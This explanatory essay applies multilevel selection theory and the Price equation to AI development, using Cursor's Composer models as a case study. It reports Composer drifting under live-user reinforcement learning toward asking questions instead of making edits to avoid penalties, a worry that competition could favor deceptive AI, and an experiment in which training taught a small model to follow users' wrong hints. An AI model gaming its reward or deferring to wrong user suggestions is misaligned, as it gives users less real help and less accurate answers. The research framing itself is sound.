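# Levels of selection in AI development, from gradient descent to market competition

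## What are the levels at which AI systems are selected?

In AI development, a level of selection is a stage at which some variants of a system survive or grow stronger while others drop out. The phrase comes from evolutionary biology, where researchers have long argued over whether natural selection works on genes, organisms or whole groups. An AI system passes through at least four such stages. During a training run, an algorithm strengthens some of the system's tendencies and weakens others. Between runs, researchers choose which training methods to keep. Product teams pick which finished models to ship, and customers and investors decide which companies get the money to build the next models.

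These stages can favor different traits. A behavior that scores well in training may put off the product team, and a model the product team likes may sell badly. So explaining why AI systems increasingly carry out long tasks on their own, or changing how much they do so, requires working out which stage produced that behavior.

### One coding assistant, from training to sale

The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes in unusual detail how Cursor, a company that makes a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, built its model Composer 2. The model is an agent that takes a request in plain language, then reads files, runs commands and edits code in a series of steps.

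A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing and code, a stage called pretraining. After each batch of text, an algorithm called gradient descent slightly adjusts the model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its output) in the direction that would have reduced its error. Cursor skipped the most expensive part of this process by starting from Kimi K2.5, a model with about a trillion weights that the Chinese company Moonshot AI had released for others to build on. Cursor chose Kimi based on its own tests of coding knowledge and related skills, and on how efficiently the model runs. That choice is somewhat risky because, as *Before They Can Solve* (2026) points out, developers pick a base model before its abilities as an agent can show. The available tests either require agent skills that a base model lacks or measure isolated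 coding skills that don't reliably predict its later abilities as an agent.

Cursor then pretrained Kimi further, mostly on code, before training it with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to scores for what it does. The training system gives the model a coding problem, scores several separate attempts at it, and changes the weights to make the better attempts more likely and the worse ones less likely. When a long task fills the model's context window, the model summarizes its work so far and continues from the summary. The final score applies to every step in the chain, including the summaries, so a summary that loses vital information becomes less likely even if the failure it causes comes much later.

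During training, the system periodically saves a checkpoint, a copy of the weights at that moment. The training recipe consists of the data, scoring rules, practice environments and settings that define the run.

Researchers revise training recipes by trial. To find out whether extra pretraining was worthwhile, Cursor gave a smaller model three different amounts of it, then put each version through the same reinforcement learning. The versions that predicted code better also earned more reward. Another technique, which ignores attempts that run too long, showed no benefit at small scale, so Cursor left it out. The researchers also made some revisions during training. When Composer began to leave long stretches of reasoning in code comments, or to use the command line instead of its other tools, they added rewards to correct the behavior.

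A release candidate is a finished version that the company may or may not ship. According to an account of a developer talk on the AI Engineer conference's site, users liked the speed of Cursor's first candidates, the early Composer prototypes, but did not find them capable enough for daily work. Cursor's practical standard for release became whether its own developers would choose to use a checkpoint every day. For Composer 2, Cursor also tested how the model handles ambiguous requests, interruptions, and questions that call for an answer but no edits.

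The next level of selection is the market. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that the next version, Composer 2.5, followed the Composer 2 recipe and ranked third on an independent index of coding agents, and second on cost per task. By then, larger companies wanted to buy Cursor. According to Fortune (2026), SpaceX, which had merged with Elon Musk's AI company xAI, wanted a coding agent to compete with those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Google. Its $60 billion purchase of Cursor took effect on August 14, 2026, according to The Next Web's *SpaceX has closed its $60bn Cursor deal*. Two weeks later, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that it meant to stop providing its models to Cursor, with a proposed cutoff of November 12, because it could not be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms of service.

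Four levels of selection appear in this history:

| Level | What varies | What decides | What survives | What passes to the next round | Length of a round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training run | Attempts at a task, and the tendencies behind them | Scoring rules, applied through gradient descent | Tendencies that led to better scores | The updated weights | Usually seconds to minutes per update |
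| Recipe | Data, rewards, environments, settings | Researchers, using small trials and benchmarks | Recipes whose models test well | The recipe with changes, sometimes the weights too | Days to months |
| Release | Checkpoints and release candidates | Product teams, using internal tests and trial use | The version that ships | User data, and often a starting point for the next version | Weeks to months |
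| Market | Firms and their products | Buyers, investors, acquirers, suppliers | Firms that win revenue and capital | Money, computing power, staff, practices that rivals copy | Quarters to years |

These durations are typical, but Cursor has shortened some of them considerably. *SpaceX Purchases Cursor, a Claude Code and OpenAI Codex Competitor* quotes a company statement that Composer went through three generations within six months, with substantial changes to the recipe between them. Cursor takes 1.5 to 2 hours to deploy a checkpoint of its autocomplete model to users and collect the data for the next training step. This makes a single training step slower than usual but a release much faster. The levels differ in who or what makes the selection, and on what evidence.

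The evidence can differ even when the same few people choose. *Paritok-4B* (2026) describes such a case in the development of a small model that shortens the working context of coding agents. The developers saved a checkpoint every 200 steps and compared the last five on test material unlike the training data. The final checkpoint came closest to the output of the "teacher" it was learning to imitate, yet compressed text the least. Step 2,200 looked best on the published measurements, but the developers released step 2,000 because it alone passed all four tests on real work.

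### Goal-achieving behavior

Goal-achieving behavior is behavior that adjusts to bring about an outcome over many steps and despite obstacles. An observer can recognize it without looking inside the system, because the system continues toward the outcome after a failure, switches to other means when the first ones don't work, and takes early steps that make sense only in light of a much later result.

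One of Cursor's test problems requires all of this. A developer briefly complains that a program reports failure even though its second and third attempts succeeded. The logs contain warnings unrelated to the fault. The cause is a build tool that mistranslates one line of the code, so an old error carries over into later attempts. To solve the problem, an agent has to abandon the obvious explanations and keep looking.

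An agent that solves the task might have a stable inner goal, meaning a lasting internal representation of some outcome that guides its behavior across situations, including unfamiliar ones. Or it might have many habits, such as rereading the logs whenever a fix fails, that together lead to the same repair. Solving the task doesn't show which, because both kinds of agent would earn the same score. They could behave differently in a situation where the habits no longer serve the outcome. Selection by scoring rules, product tests and buyers depends mostly on what a system does, so the four levels can be compared on behavior.

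The levels can be compared using a single trait, such as the share of long tasks that an assistant finishes without asking the user any questions. "Long" might mean work that would take a skilled programmer more than an hour. The share can rise because the assistant has become more able or because it has become less inclined to ask. A high share isn't necessarily good, because an assistant that guesses at an ambiguous request and completes the wrong job has also finished without asking. Anyone measuring this carefully would have to check that the user got what they wanted.

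The nearest thing to a public measurement is in Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which tracks how long the company's coding agent, Claude Code, works before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median stretch is about 45 seconds. Among the longest 0.1 percent of stretches, the duration nearly doubled between late September 2025 and early January 2026, from under 25 minutes to over 45, then fell slightly. The rise was smooth across model releases, which Anthropic takes as a sign that better models were only part of the cause, along with users' growing trust, more ambitious tasks and product improvements. This makes it hard to infer selection from such numbers, because the trait can change while the model stays the same.

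Claude Code also asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. When it stopped on its own, the most common reason was to offer the user a choice between approaches (35 percent of cases). In 12 percent of cases, it needed a password or other access. Many of these pauses look sensible, and Anthropic trains the model to ask when a task is ambiguous.

At Cursor, the training run favored a model that asked more questions and made fewer edits, while the engineers selected against this trait by revising the training recipe. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes training Composer on the reactions of live users, with a new checkpoint as often as every five hours. Part of the reward depended on the edits the model made. Composer drifted toward asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since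 it could not be penalized for code it never wrote. The engineers do want questions when a request is unclear, but the reward never discouraged additional questions, and the share of responses with edits would have kept falling. They noticed the decline through monitoring and stopped it by changing the reward function.

### How far each level resembles natural selection

In *The Units of Selection*, the biologist Richard Lewontin (1970) gave the standard test for whether a process can produce evolution by natural selection. Individuals must differ (variation), the differences must affect how well they survive and reproduce (differential success), and offspring must resemble their parents in the relevant respect (heredity). These conditions aren't specific to genes or even organisms. One of his examples is bare RNA molecules that copy themselves in a test tube with the help of an enzyme. When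 researchers added a substance that slows copying, a resistant mutant took over because it doubled every 2.0 minutes, while the original type doubled every 4.1.

Lewontin also described cases in which two levels conflict. In an *Aspergillus* mold, abnormal particles inside the cell multiply at the expense of normal ones, but a mold that contains only abnormal particles dies. Selection among organisms therefore acts against the same particles that selection within the cell favors.

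Later writers have amended the test. In *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, Godfrey-Smith (2007) notes that the trait must be heritable, but success need not be. If tall parents have more children and height runs in families, the next generation will be taller even if height no longer gives them an advantage. He also accepts directed variation, which matters for AI because researchers seldom change a recipe at random. He treats pure culling, where some individuals die and none reproduce, as only part of the process.

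The four levels meet the conditions unevenly:

- **Training run.** Attempts vary, scores separate them and the weights carry the effect forward, but there is usually one model that changes and no population of models that reproduce, so it is disputed ground whether this is selection at all.
- **Recipe.** This level fits best, since researchers try variants, prefer those with better results and copy them with changes, as Cursor did between Composer 2 and 2.5.
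- **Release.** Candidates vary and most never ship, which is culling, and heredity enters only where the chosen version becomes the parent of the next one or supplies its training data.
- **Market.** Firms differ and some do far better than others, but they mostly grow, shrink or merge, and what they hand on is a loose mixture of money, staff and imitated practice.

At the recipe level, researchers test a trained model but copy the recipe used to train it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* (2005) draws the same distinction in biology, between the entity that interacts with its environment, such as a deer that outruns a predator, and the entity that gets copied, such as the deer's genes. It argues that much of the debate over "the" unit of selection comes from treating such distinct questions as one. Using a single number for how strongly a level selects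 would invite the same confusion. Biologists have a more careful tool in the Price equation, which splits the change in a trait into a part due to selection and a part due to imperfect copying.

### Development and evolution

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) offers an alternative scheme with two parts instead of the table's four. It compares gradient descent on one model to the biological development of a single organism. Developers, consumers and regulators then influence which models people use, ban or copy, and the paper compares their choices to the forces that determine whether an organism survives and reproduces.

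The same chapter nevertheless calls gradient descent the most salient selection pressure in making today's most powerful systems, and suggests that replacing models after deployment could matter more in future. This is hard to reconcile with the comparison to development. Lewontin points out that cell types in a growing body divide at different rates, so the adult's shape is in a broad sense the result of selection among cells. Development at one level can therefore contain selection at a lower one, which partly resolves the conflict.

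Hammond and colleagues worry most that competition could favor aggression or deception, as it arguably did in human evolution, if developers choose systems by how well they do relative to others, so that one agent's loss is another's gain. They report an experiment by Vallinder and Hughes in which copies of a language model played a repeated cooperation game over several generations, and later agents could inherit successful strategies. Populations of Claude cooperated about 80 to 90 percent of the time throughout. GPT-4 began near 70 percent and declined, and Gemini often fell below 60. These are old models in a toy setting. Still, the same selection rule produced different results depending on the starting model, which suggests that selection at a later level is limited by the traits that earlier levels produced.

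*Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (2026) divides the levels similarly. It treats fine-tuning from a parent checkpoint as inheritance, new data mixes or training objectives as variation, and benchmark scores, which steer deployment and funding, as selection. Both schemes merge the levels of recipe, release and market. That is reasonable in a simulation, but it hides disagreements like the one over Paritok's checkpoints and puts a researcher who edits a reward function in the same category as a customer who cancels a subscription.

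Distinguishing the levels makes it possible to ask which one most shapes goal-achieving behavior. The training run makes by far the most changes, but people choose the training recipe, and the market limits which recipes a firm can afford to try. A second question is which levels anyone can govern, and how, since the most influential level may not be the easiest to steer. Cursor's engineers could correct a reward function once they saw the edits disappearing, but nobody has that kind of control over what buyers want.

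## How does evolutionary theory measure selection at several levels at once?

To decide which level of selection matters most, evolutionary biologists need a way to divide one change among several levels. They usually use an equation that George Price published in 1970 and extended to groups in 1972. The equation compares the average of a trait in two collections, normally a generation and its offspring. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, stresses that the collections need not be biological, and *Quantifying the Selective, Stochastic, and Complementary Drivers of Institutional Evolution* applies the equation to online communities. It works equally well for AI models and the firms that make them.

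### The Price equation

Each model in a set of models on the market has a trait value z, here again the share of long tasks it finishes without asking the user anything. A model's successors are the later models that developers build from it. Its fitness, w, is its number of successors divided by the average number per model, so fitness averages 1 across the set. Δz is the average trait value of a model's successors minus the model's own trait value. E(…) means the average over the original models.

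1. The old average of the trait is E(z).
2. A model's successors have an average trait of z + Δz, and their share of the new set is proportional to w. The new average is therefore E(w(z + Δz)), which equals E(wz) + E(wΔz).
3. Subtracting the old average from the new one gives E(wz) − E(z) + E(wΔz).
4. Because E(w) is 1, E(z) can be written as E(w)E(z). The first part then becomes E(wz) − E(w)E(z), which is the definition of the covariance between fitness and the trait.

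The result is the Price equation:

change in the average trait = Cov(w, z) + E(wΔz)

The covariance is the selection term. It is positive when models with more of the trait tend to leave more successors, and zero when all models have the same trait value or when the trait has no statistical association with success. Gardner points out that it equals the variance of the trait multiplied by the slope of the best-fitting straight line relating fitness to the trait. This equality is exact even when the true relationship is a curve. The two factors match Darwin's argument that selection needs both variation and a link between that variation and success.

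E(wΔz) is the transmission term, the average difference between successors and their predecessors, weighted by how many successors each predecessor left. Mutation can produce such differences in biology, while most of those in AI development are deliberate.

### Two firms and four models

When the models belong to firms, the selection term itself splits in two:

Cov(w, z) = Cov(W, Z) + average of Cov(w, z) within each firm

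W is the average fitness of a firm's models, and Z is their average trait value. Cov(W, Z) measures selection between firms, and the other term measures selection within them. The two terms can have opposite signs, as an invented example with two firms shows.

| | Trait (z) | Fitness (w) |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A, first model | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Firm A, second model | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Firm A, average | 0.3 | 0.8 |
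| Firm B, first model | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| Firm B, second model | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Firm B, average | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| All models, average | 0.5 | 1.0 |

Firm A is 0.2 below the overall average in both trait and fitness, and firm B is 0.2 above it in both. Multiplying the two deviations gives 0.04 for each firm, so selection between firms contributes +0.04. Within firm A, the model with the lower trait value has the higher fitness. Each model's trait differs from the firm's average by 0.1 and its fitness by 0.2 in the opposite direction, so the product is −0.02. Firm B has the same deviations, so selection within firms contributes −0.02.

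The average therefore rises by 0.02, from 0.50 to 0.52. Counting successors gives the same result, since if the four models leave 10, 6, 14 and 10 successors that exactly resemble them, the average of those 40 is 0.52. Models as a whole become more autonomous even though each firm builds more on its less autonomous model, because firm B produces 24 of the 40 successors.

The same reversal occurs in microbes. *Cooperation in Microbial Populations* (2019) describes populations in which some individuals lose fitness by providing a public good and free-riders avoid that loss. Free-riders become more common within every group, but groups with more cooperators can do better, and when they do, the average level of cooperation rises.

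The reversal depends on similar models being in the same firm. If firm A instead had the models with traits 0.2 and 0.8, and firm B those with 0.4 and 0.6, both firms would average 0.5. Selection between firms would then be zero, even if one firm were more successful than the other. Biologists call the clustering of similar individuals positive assortment. According to *Kin and multilevel selection in social evolution*, it gives selection between groups more scope because it makes the members of each group more alike. If firms copied one another's recipes, their averages would converge, which would tend to reduce that scope.

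### Lower-level selection appears as transmission

Now suppose both firms train every successor to score 0.10 higher than its predecessor. Δz is then 0.10 for every model, so the transmission term is 0.10, which is five-sixths of the total change of 0.12.

Selection among the four existing models changes only their proportions, so it alone cannot raise the average above 0.8, the highest value among them. Training can raise the average further because the successors of firm B's second model reach 0.9. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy draws a related contrast between peppered moths, whose dark form simply became more common, and Darwin's finches, whose beaks took new shapes as modifications accumulated over many rounds of selection.

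But selection at lower levels also contributed to the extra 0.10. Researchers may have trained dozens of versions and kept only one, and scoring rules shaped each version during training. Someone who compares only finished models sees just the difference between a model and its successor, and so records this lower-level selection as transmission at the level above.

Suppose an investor tracks the two firms but ignores individual models. Without the extra training, firm A's average falls from 0.300 to 0.275 and firm B's from 0.700 to about 0.683, because each builds more on its less autonomous model. Weighted by the firms' fitness, these changes average −0.02. This is the effect of selection within firms, but the investor would count it as transmission. *The Price equation program* (2018) uses the equation this way, with the second term representing change within groups.

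With the training included, the investor and someone tracking individual models both find a total change of 0.12, but the investor attributes 0.04 to selection and 0.08 to transmission, while the other attributes 0.02 to selection and 0.10 to transmission. *Chemical Heredity as Group Selection at the Molecular Level* (2018) avoids this ambiguity by using three terms, which here are 0.04 for selection between firms, −0.02 for selection within firms and 0.10 for transmission. Even these terms can include selection at further levels. If gradient descent counts as selection, for example, part of the 0.10 would move from transmission to selection. A small selection term at one level is therefore weak evidence that selection had little effect.

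### Two senses of multi-level selection

In the example, a firm's fitness is the average number of successors its models leave. But firms can also have successors of their own. In 1988, the biologists John Damuth and Lorraine Heisler distinguished two kinds of multi-level selection that researchers had been treating as one.

In multi-level selection 1, the researcher counts individuals, and groups matter because membership affects an individual's success. For AI, this means counting models. A firm with many customers, plenty of computing power and a trusted brand gives its models more chances to become the basis of later ones. The two-firm calculation uses this approach.

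In multi-level selection 2, the researcher counts groups, which survive, die out, split or found new groups. In AI, these groups are firms. A firm reproduces when its employees leave to start another company and take its methods with them, as former OpenAI employees did when they founded Anthropic. The trait under selection could be one that no single model has, such as a rule about who approves a release.

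The average across models can rise while the average across firms falls. Suppose that two groups of employees leave firm A, and its successor models are split evenly among three small companies, while firm B stays whole. The models are the same as before, so their average still rises to 0.52. But three of the four firms now average 0.275 each, so the average across firms falls from 0.50 to about 0.38. It would be correct to say both that autonomy spread among models and that it declined among firms.

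Some cases fit neither description. *Three Paths Through the Levels of Selection* (Krupp, 2024) discusses a social amoeba whose cells, when starved, gather into a slug that crawls to a better place and turns into a stalk with spores. The slug's success determines how many new cells there will be, but slugs don't produce other slugs. Krupp jokingly calls this "collective fitness 1.5". Most AI firms resemble the slug because they constantly produce new models but rarely produce new firms.

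Biologists also disagree about whether the two senses name different processes or two ways of representing the same one. Martins and Nomura (2026), in *Beyond formal equivalence*, reviewed 94 studies of group and multi-level selection models and found that a study's main question did not predict which sense it used. Of the 56 studies that mainly asked which entity selection acts on, 25 used one sense, 25 used the other, and 6 mixed them. Martins and Nomura still find the distinction useful for specifying what changes and how fitness is attributed.

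### The equation is accounting

The Price equation follows from definitions, so it holds for any set of numbers, which critics consider a weakness. Gardner recounts that van Veelen and colleagues compared the equation to a footballer who, asked how his team will win the next match, answers that it will score more goals than the other side. *Towards a mechanistic foundation of evolutionary theory* describes the equation as a way to visualize data about a single generation, and says it is not really a model.

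The two-firm example shows the equation's limits. The equation correctly splits the rise to 0.52 but doesn't forecast the next round, which would require knowing why firm B's models did well and whether that reason will persist. *Natural Selection beyond Life?* notes that pure chance can inflate the covariance, and with only four models, a single large contract might explain firm B's advantage. *The general version of Hamilton’s rule* objects that writers in this tradition use regression coefficients without the usual concern for model choice and statistical significance.

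Even when a covariance isn't due to luck, the trait may not be its cause. Krupp retells an example from the philosopher Elliott Sober about a toy that contains large white marbles and small gray ones. When the toy is shaken, the small marbles fall through holes to the bottom. This is selection *of* gray marbles, but selection *for* small size. Similarly, Firm B may have won customers with low prices while its models happened to be more autonomous. Autonomy would then be a correlated trait, one that spreads because it occurs alongside what buyers reward, and the equation would still give +0.04 between firms.

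The boundary between the equation's two terms isn't fixed either. Fitness appears in both, but Krupp's alternative version removes it from the transmission term by using the successors' traits in the covariance. Suppose the firms put more training effort into the models that do best, so that each model's successors gain 0.10 times its fitness. The average then rises by 0.128. The standard equation assigns 0.020 to selection and 0.108 to transmission, while the alternative assigns 0.028 and 0.100. The 0.008 difference comes from giving the successors of fitter models larger gains, which involves both selection and transmission.

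Gardner accepts that the Price equation predicts nothing, but replies that its purpose is to define selection, so that researchers can be sure they mean the same thing by it. Similarly, saying that a team wins "by scoring more goals" is useful to a child who doesn't know the aim of football. This is a good defense of the equation as a definition, but it gives much less support to statements like "the market caused a rise of 0.04", which need evidence about what would have happened in a different market.

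### The same change assigned to different levels

Contextual analysis is the main alternative way to divide selection between levels, and the Stanford Encyclopedia describes it as the method most commonly used in empirical studies today. It uses regression to predict each individual's fitness from its own trait and the average trait of its group. Each coefficient measures how fitness changes with one of these while the other stays fixed. Researchers calculate each level's contribution by multiplying the coefficient for an individual's own trait by the variance among individuals, and the coefficient for the group average by the variance among groups.

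The regression w = 0.5 − 2z + 3Z fits the two firms perfectly, with z as a model's own trait and Z as its firm's average. The variance is 0.05 among models and 0.04 among firms, so a model's own trait contributes −2 × 0.05 = −0.10 and its firm's average contributes 3 × 0.04 = +0.12. These sum to 0.02, as in the Price equation, but both are much larger in magnitude than that equation's terms of −0.02 and +0.04.

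In other cases, the two methods lead to different conclusions about whether selection acts at a given level at all. In the table, the four models have the same trait values as before, and only their fitness changes.

| Case | Price: within firms | Price: between firms | Contextual: own trait | Contextual: firm average | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | −0.02 | +0.04 | −0.10 | +0.12 | +0.02 |
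| Fitness depends only on the model's own trait | +0.01 | +0.04 | +0.05 | 0 | +0.05 |
| Each firm can support a fixed number of successors | +0.01 | 0 | +0.05 | −0.04 | +0.01 |

In the second case, buyers judge every model by its own autonomy, regardless of who made it, so fitness rises from 0.7 to 1.3 across the four models. Firm B does better because it happens to have the two best models. The Price equation still attributes 0.04 of the 0.05 to selection between firms, the same amount as in the original example. Contextual analysis attributes none of it to selection between firms, which seems right.

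The third case favors the Price equation. Each firm has a fixed amount of computing power, which limits the number of successors it can support, so its two models compete for shares. In both firms, the more autonomous model has fitness 1.1 and the other has 0.9. The firms have the same average fitness, so it is hard to see how selection could act between them, and the Price equation puts selection between firms at zero. Contextual analysis puts it at −0.04. A model with autonomy 0.4 does well in firm A, where its rival has 0.2, while a model with autonomy 0.6 does badly in firm B, where its rival has 0.8. The regression counts this effect of a more autonomous rival as an effect of the firm.

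Biologists call this third situation soft selection, and they disagree about how to interpret it. Krupp reports that Charles Goodnight, who favors contextual analysis, defends its conclusion that higher-level selection is present and exactly cancels the effect that lower-level selection would otherwise have on groups. Krupp responds that fixed resources already explain why groups do equally well, so no opposing force is needed. Krupp's explanation is more convincing for the two firms, since a cap on computing power would make them do equally well whatever their models were like.

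### Group selection and kin selection

These technical disputes stem from an older one about altruism, behavior that reduces an individual's own reproduction and increases that of others. Before the 1960s, biologists often explained such behavior as good for the group or species. In 1962, V. C. Wynne-Edwards proposed that animals limit their own breeding because groups that do so avoid exhausting their food. John Maynard Smith and George Williams replied that selfish individuals would usually spread within such groups faster than selection between groups could remove them.

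Kin selection offered another explanation, that an altruist can spread its genes by helping relatives that also carry them. Hamilton's rule, named after the biologist W. D. Hamilton, states that the behavior spreads when rb > c, where r is the relatedness between altruist and recipient, b is the benefit to the recipient and c is the cost to the altruist. In the general version of the rule, r is a statistical measure of how well one individual's trait predicts its partner's, which can be calculated without a family tree.

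The two firms can therefore also be described in these terms, with the two models in each firm treated as partners. In a regression, each unit of a model's own autonomy reduces its fitness by 0.5, while each unit of its partner's autonomy increases it by 1.5. Relatedness is 0.6 because models in the same firm resemble each other. So rb − c is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, and multiplying this by the variance of 0.05 gives 0.02, as before. This is a third way to divide the same result for the same models, with −0.025 from a model's own autonomy and +0.045 from its partner's.

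This is why Gardner thinks kin selection and group selection are two descriptions of one process, and that the decades of argument between their supporters have been largely pointless. *Kin and multilevel selection in social evolution* reports that most biologists regard the two as formally equivalent, though a growing number disagree.

Of the 68 studies in Martins and Nomura's review that seriously discussed equivalence, 12 affirmed it without limiting what it explains, 53 accepted it only with qualifications or in some cases, and 3 rejected it. The review covered only papers that engage with group or multi-level selection models, so these counts don't measure opinion among biologists generally, and one person did all the coding. Still, the pattern suggests that most of these writers accept the algebra and disagree about what follows from it. Two formulas can give the same total of 0.02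 but imply different causes, and anyone who wanted to change the total would need to know the actual cause.

### Okasha's causal test and the replies

The philosopher Samir Okasha has probably done the most to make this a question about causes. Krupp, who builds on Okasha's work, summarizes two stages of it. In *Evolution and the Levels of Selection* (2006), Okasha compared the Price equation with contextual analysis and showed that each gives the wrong answer in some cases, including the two that the table adapts to firms. He also described a case that contextual analysis cannot detect.

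Alleles are alternative versions of a gene. In this example, each organism carries two, each either A or B. An organism with two A alleles passes on 16 copies, one with A and B passes on 12, and one with two B alleles passes on 8. In the mixed organism, A gets 8 of the 12 copies rather than half. Selection is acting both inside organisms, where A outcompetes B, and between them, where organisms with more A alleles do better. But an A allele always leaves 8 copies and a B allele always leaves 4, whatever their partner, so contextual analysis attributes all the selection to the alleles. These numbers have the same form as those in the case where buyers judge every model by its own autonomy, so no statistical method could distinguish the two cases from the numbers alone.

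In 2016, Okasha proposed using knowledge of the mechanism to settle such cases. Selection acts at the level whose fitness the trait directly affects. If a trait helps an allele take more than its share within an organism, selection acts on alleles. If it helps the organism find food, and the alleles gain only because the organism survives, selection acts on organisms. Krupp diagrams these relationships with an arrow for each direct cause.

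Applying the test to the original example requires facts beyond the fitness values, because two different buying patterns could produce the same values. Buyers might first choose a supplier because its whole range handles long jobs well, and only then choose a model. Autonomy would then directly affect the firm's success. Or buyers might compare individual models from all suppliers, so that one model's sales help the same supplier's other model only through shared computing power. Interviews with buyers, or an experiment that offers the same model under two brands, could help to distinguish these patterns.

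The proposal has drawn several replies:

- **Contextual analysis extends the Price equation.** *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation* (2012) rejects Okasha's treatment of them as alternatives. Contextual analysis adds a specific hypothesis about the causes of fitness to an equation that is neutral about causes, so comparing them as rivals makes no sense.
- **Contextual analysis doesn't measure group selection.** Gardner argues that it still takes the individual as the unit and the individual's fitness as the thing that matters. Group selection in the traditional sense requires groups to have fitness of their own.
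- **A causal reading needs less machinery.** *Causal attribution by the chain rule* credits Okasha, Jun Otsuka and others with giving these equations a causal interpretation, but argues that the same insight follows from a much simpler mathematical rule.

The reply about extension is algebraically correct, since substituting the regression into the selection term gives the contextual formula. But it does not solve Okasha's practical problem, because a researcher must still choose which causes to include in the regression. Field biologists face the same difficulty. *Multilevel selection on individual and group social behaviour in the wild* applied contextual analysis to 19 years of data on a wild mammal and found signs of selection at two levels of social life, but concluded that only experiments could establish the causes.

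Experimenters can also create the higher level on purpose. Krupp cites work by William Muir, who kept hens in cages and chose breeding stock by the total egg production of each cage. A hen's chance of having descendants then depended on how her whole cage performed. Krupp uses the term "vehicle" for anything that makes its members gain or lose together, even something as crude as a cage.

AI firms are only partly vehicles in this sense. If a company fails and its models are closed, they all lose their chance of successors together. But when its product team chooses between two of those models, one benefits at the other's expense. A model whose weights are public can also outlast its company. The Kimi line, for example, could continue through Composer 2 even if Moonshot AI went out of business.

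## Is gradient descent a form of selection?

The usual objection to calling gradient descent selection is that it repeatedly adjusts a single set of weights, with no population of rival models, no culling and no offspring. *Optimisation selective versus predictive*, a post on the forum LessWrong, listed gradient descent on Atari games as a selective process, alongside bacteria evolving antibiotic resistance. A commenter objected that gradient descent has no pool of competing candidates.

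Another commenter suggested that the candidates are the possible next steps, since the weights could move in any direction and the algorithm picks one. These steps compete only in a metaphorical sense, because the algorithm calculates a single direction without trying out different steps and comparing the results.

The model's outputs are a better candidate for the population. A language model assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt, so sampling the same prompt a thousand times produces a range of responses. In reinforcement learning, these responses receive different rewards, and each update changes how common they are.

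### Outputs as the population

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, express this idea as an equation. Their population consists of pairs of a prompt x and a response a. A pair's share of the population is how often it would occur if the current model answered prompts drawn from a fixed collection.

The trait score, s(x, a), measures how much of some property a pair has. For example, it could be 1 if a coding assistant finished the task without asking a question, and 0 if it asked. The trait level is the average score across all pairs, weighted by their shares. The weighting function, ω(x, a), is a pair's share after an update divided by its share before, and it serves as fitness.

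Each new share is the old share times ω. The new shares must add up to 1, so ω averages 1 across the old shares, provided that the update doesn't make any previously impossible response possible. The rest of the algebra is the same as for models on the market, with ω in place of w, and it gives the Price equation again:

change in the trait level = Cov(ω, s) + E(ωΔs)

Here Δs is the change in a pair's own score during the update. To illustrate the selection term, suppose a coding assistant earns a reward only for completing the task, and one update makes every successful kind of attempt 10 percent more common.

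| Kind of attempt | Share before | ω | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| No questions, succeeded | 0.30 | 1.10 | 0.330 |
| No questions, failed | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.085 |
| Asked questions, succeeded | 0.30 | 1.10 | 0.330 |
| Asked questions, failed | 0.30 | 0.85 | 0.255 |

The share of attempts without questions rises from 0.400 to 0.415, and the covariance is 0.015. The reward doesn't depend on whether the assistant asks anything, but 75 percent of the attempts without questions succeed, compared with 50 percent of the others, so asking becomes rarer.

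The transmission term is zero in this example because the score depends only on the text. A transcript with no questions still has none after the update, so Δs is 0 for every pair. The same holds for any trait that researchers can read off the output.

For traits inside the model, however, the transmission term can be nonzero. Researchers might, for example, measure how strongly the model's internal activity matches a pattern associated with some concept while it processes a given text. An update can change how the model represents that text, which gives the same pair a new score.

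For output traits, then, every change counts as selection by definition under the equation. If an engineer edited the weights by hand, or a faulty disk scrambled some of them, the shares of the outputs would change, and all of that change would count as selection. A zero transmission term is therefore not evidence that training selects anything. Reinforcement learning differs from a faulty disk because the rewards cause the shares to change.

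Reinforcement learning also needs the variation that Darwin's argument requires. Soubki and colleagues used versions of GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a method that samples several responses to each prompt and reinforces those that beat the group's average. If all the responses to a prompt earn the same reward, none beats the average, so GRPO reinforces none of them.

### The hitchhiking experiments

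Soubki and colleagues use "trait hitchhiking" to mean the spread or decline of a trait that the reward function doesn't explicitly target. Their first experiment used a table of probabilities in place of a neural network. The table covered 512 prompts with 16 possible actions each, or 8,192 prompt-action pairs, and all actions began equally likely. The researchers gave each pair a random hidden quality that determined its chance of a reward. They also gave some pairs a trait that had no effect on the reward, and varied how closely the trait correlated with quality.

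Over 2,000 updates, the trait became more common when positively correlated with quality and less common when negatively correlated. It couldn't spread if no pair had it. The Price calculation matched these changes exactly, as it must when researchers can check every pair. Nobody can list every possible output of a language model, so the researchers also tested estimates from samples. With at least 64 sampled pairs per update, the estimated total change ended within 0.0052 of the true value, while smaller samples gave errors of up to 0.0244.

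In the second experiment, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a language model with about half a billion weights, on multiple-choice arithmetic. Except in the control runs, each prompt included a hint from the user, such as "My guess is B." The hints were correct 10, 25, 50, 75 or 90 percent of the time, depending on the run. The model earned a reward only for a correct answer, whether or not it agreed with the hint. Each run had 100 updates, with 16 new questions per update and eight responses to each question. The researchers ran every condition three times.

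To measure how much the hints influenced the model, the researchers used 512 separate questions, each with two versions whose hints suggested different wrong answers. They compared how often the model chose a particular wrong answer when the hint suggested it and when the hint suggested the other one. The difference is 0 for a model that ignores hints and 1 for a model that always copies them.

Models trained with hints that were correct at least half the time ended up following almost every wrong hint. Hints had almost no influence at the end of training in the 10 percent, 25 percent and no-hint groups. The final Price estimates, averaged over the three runs in each group, came within 0.033 of the measured changes.

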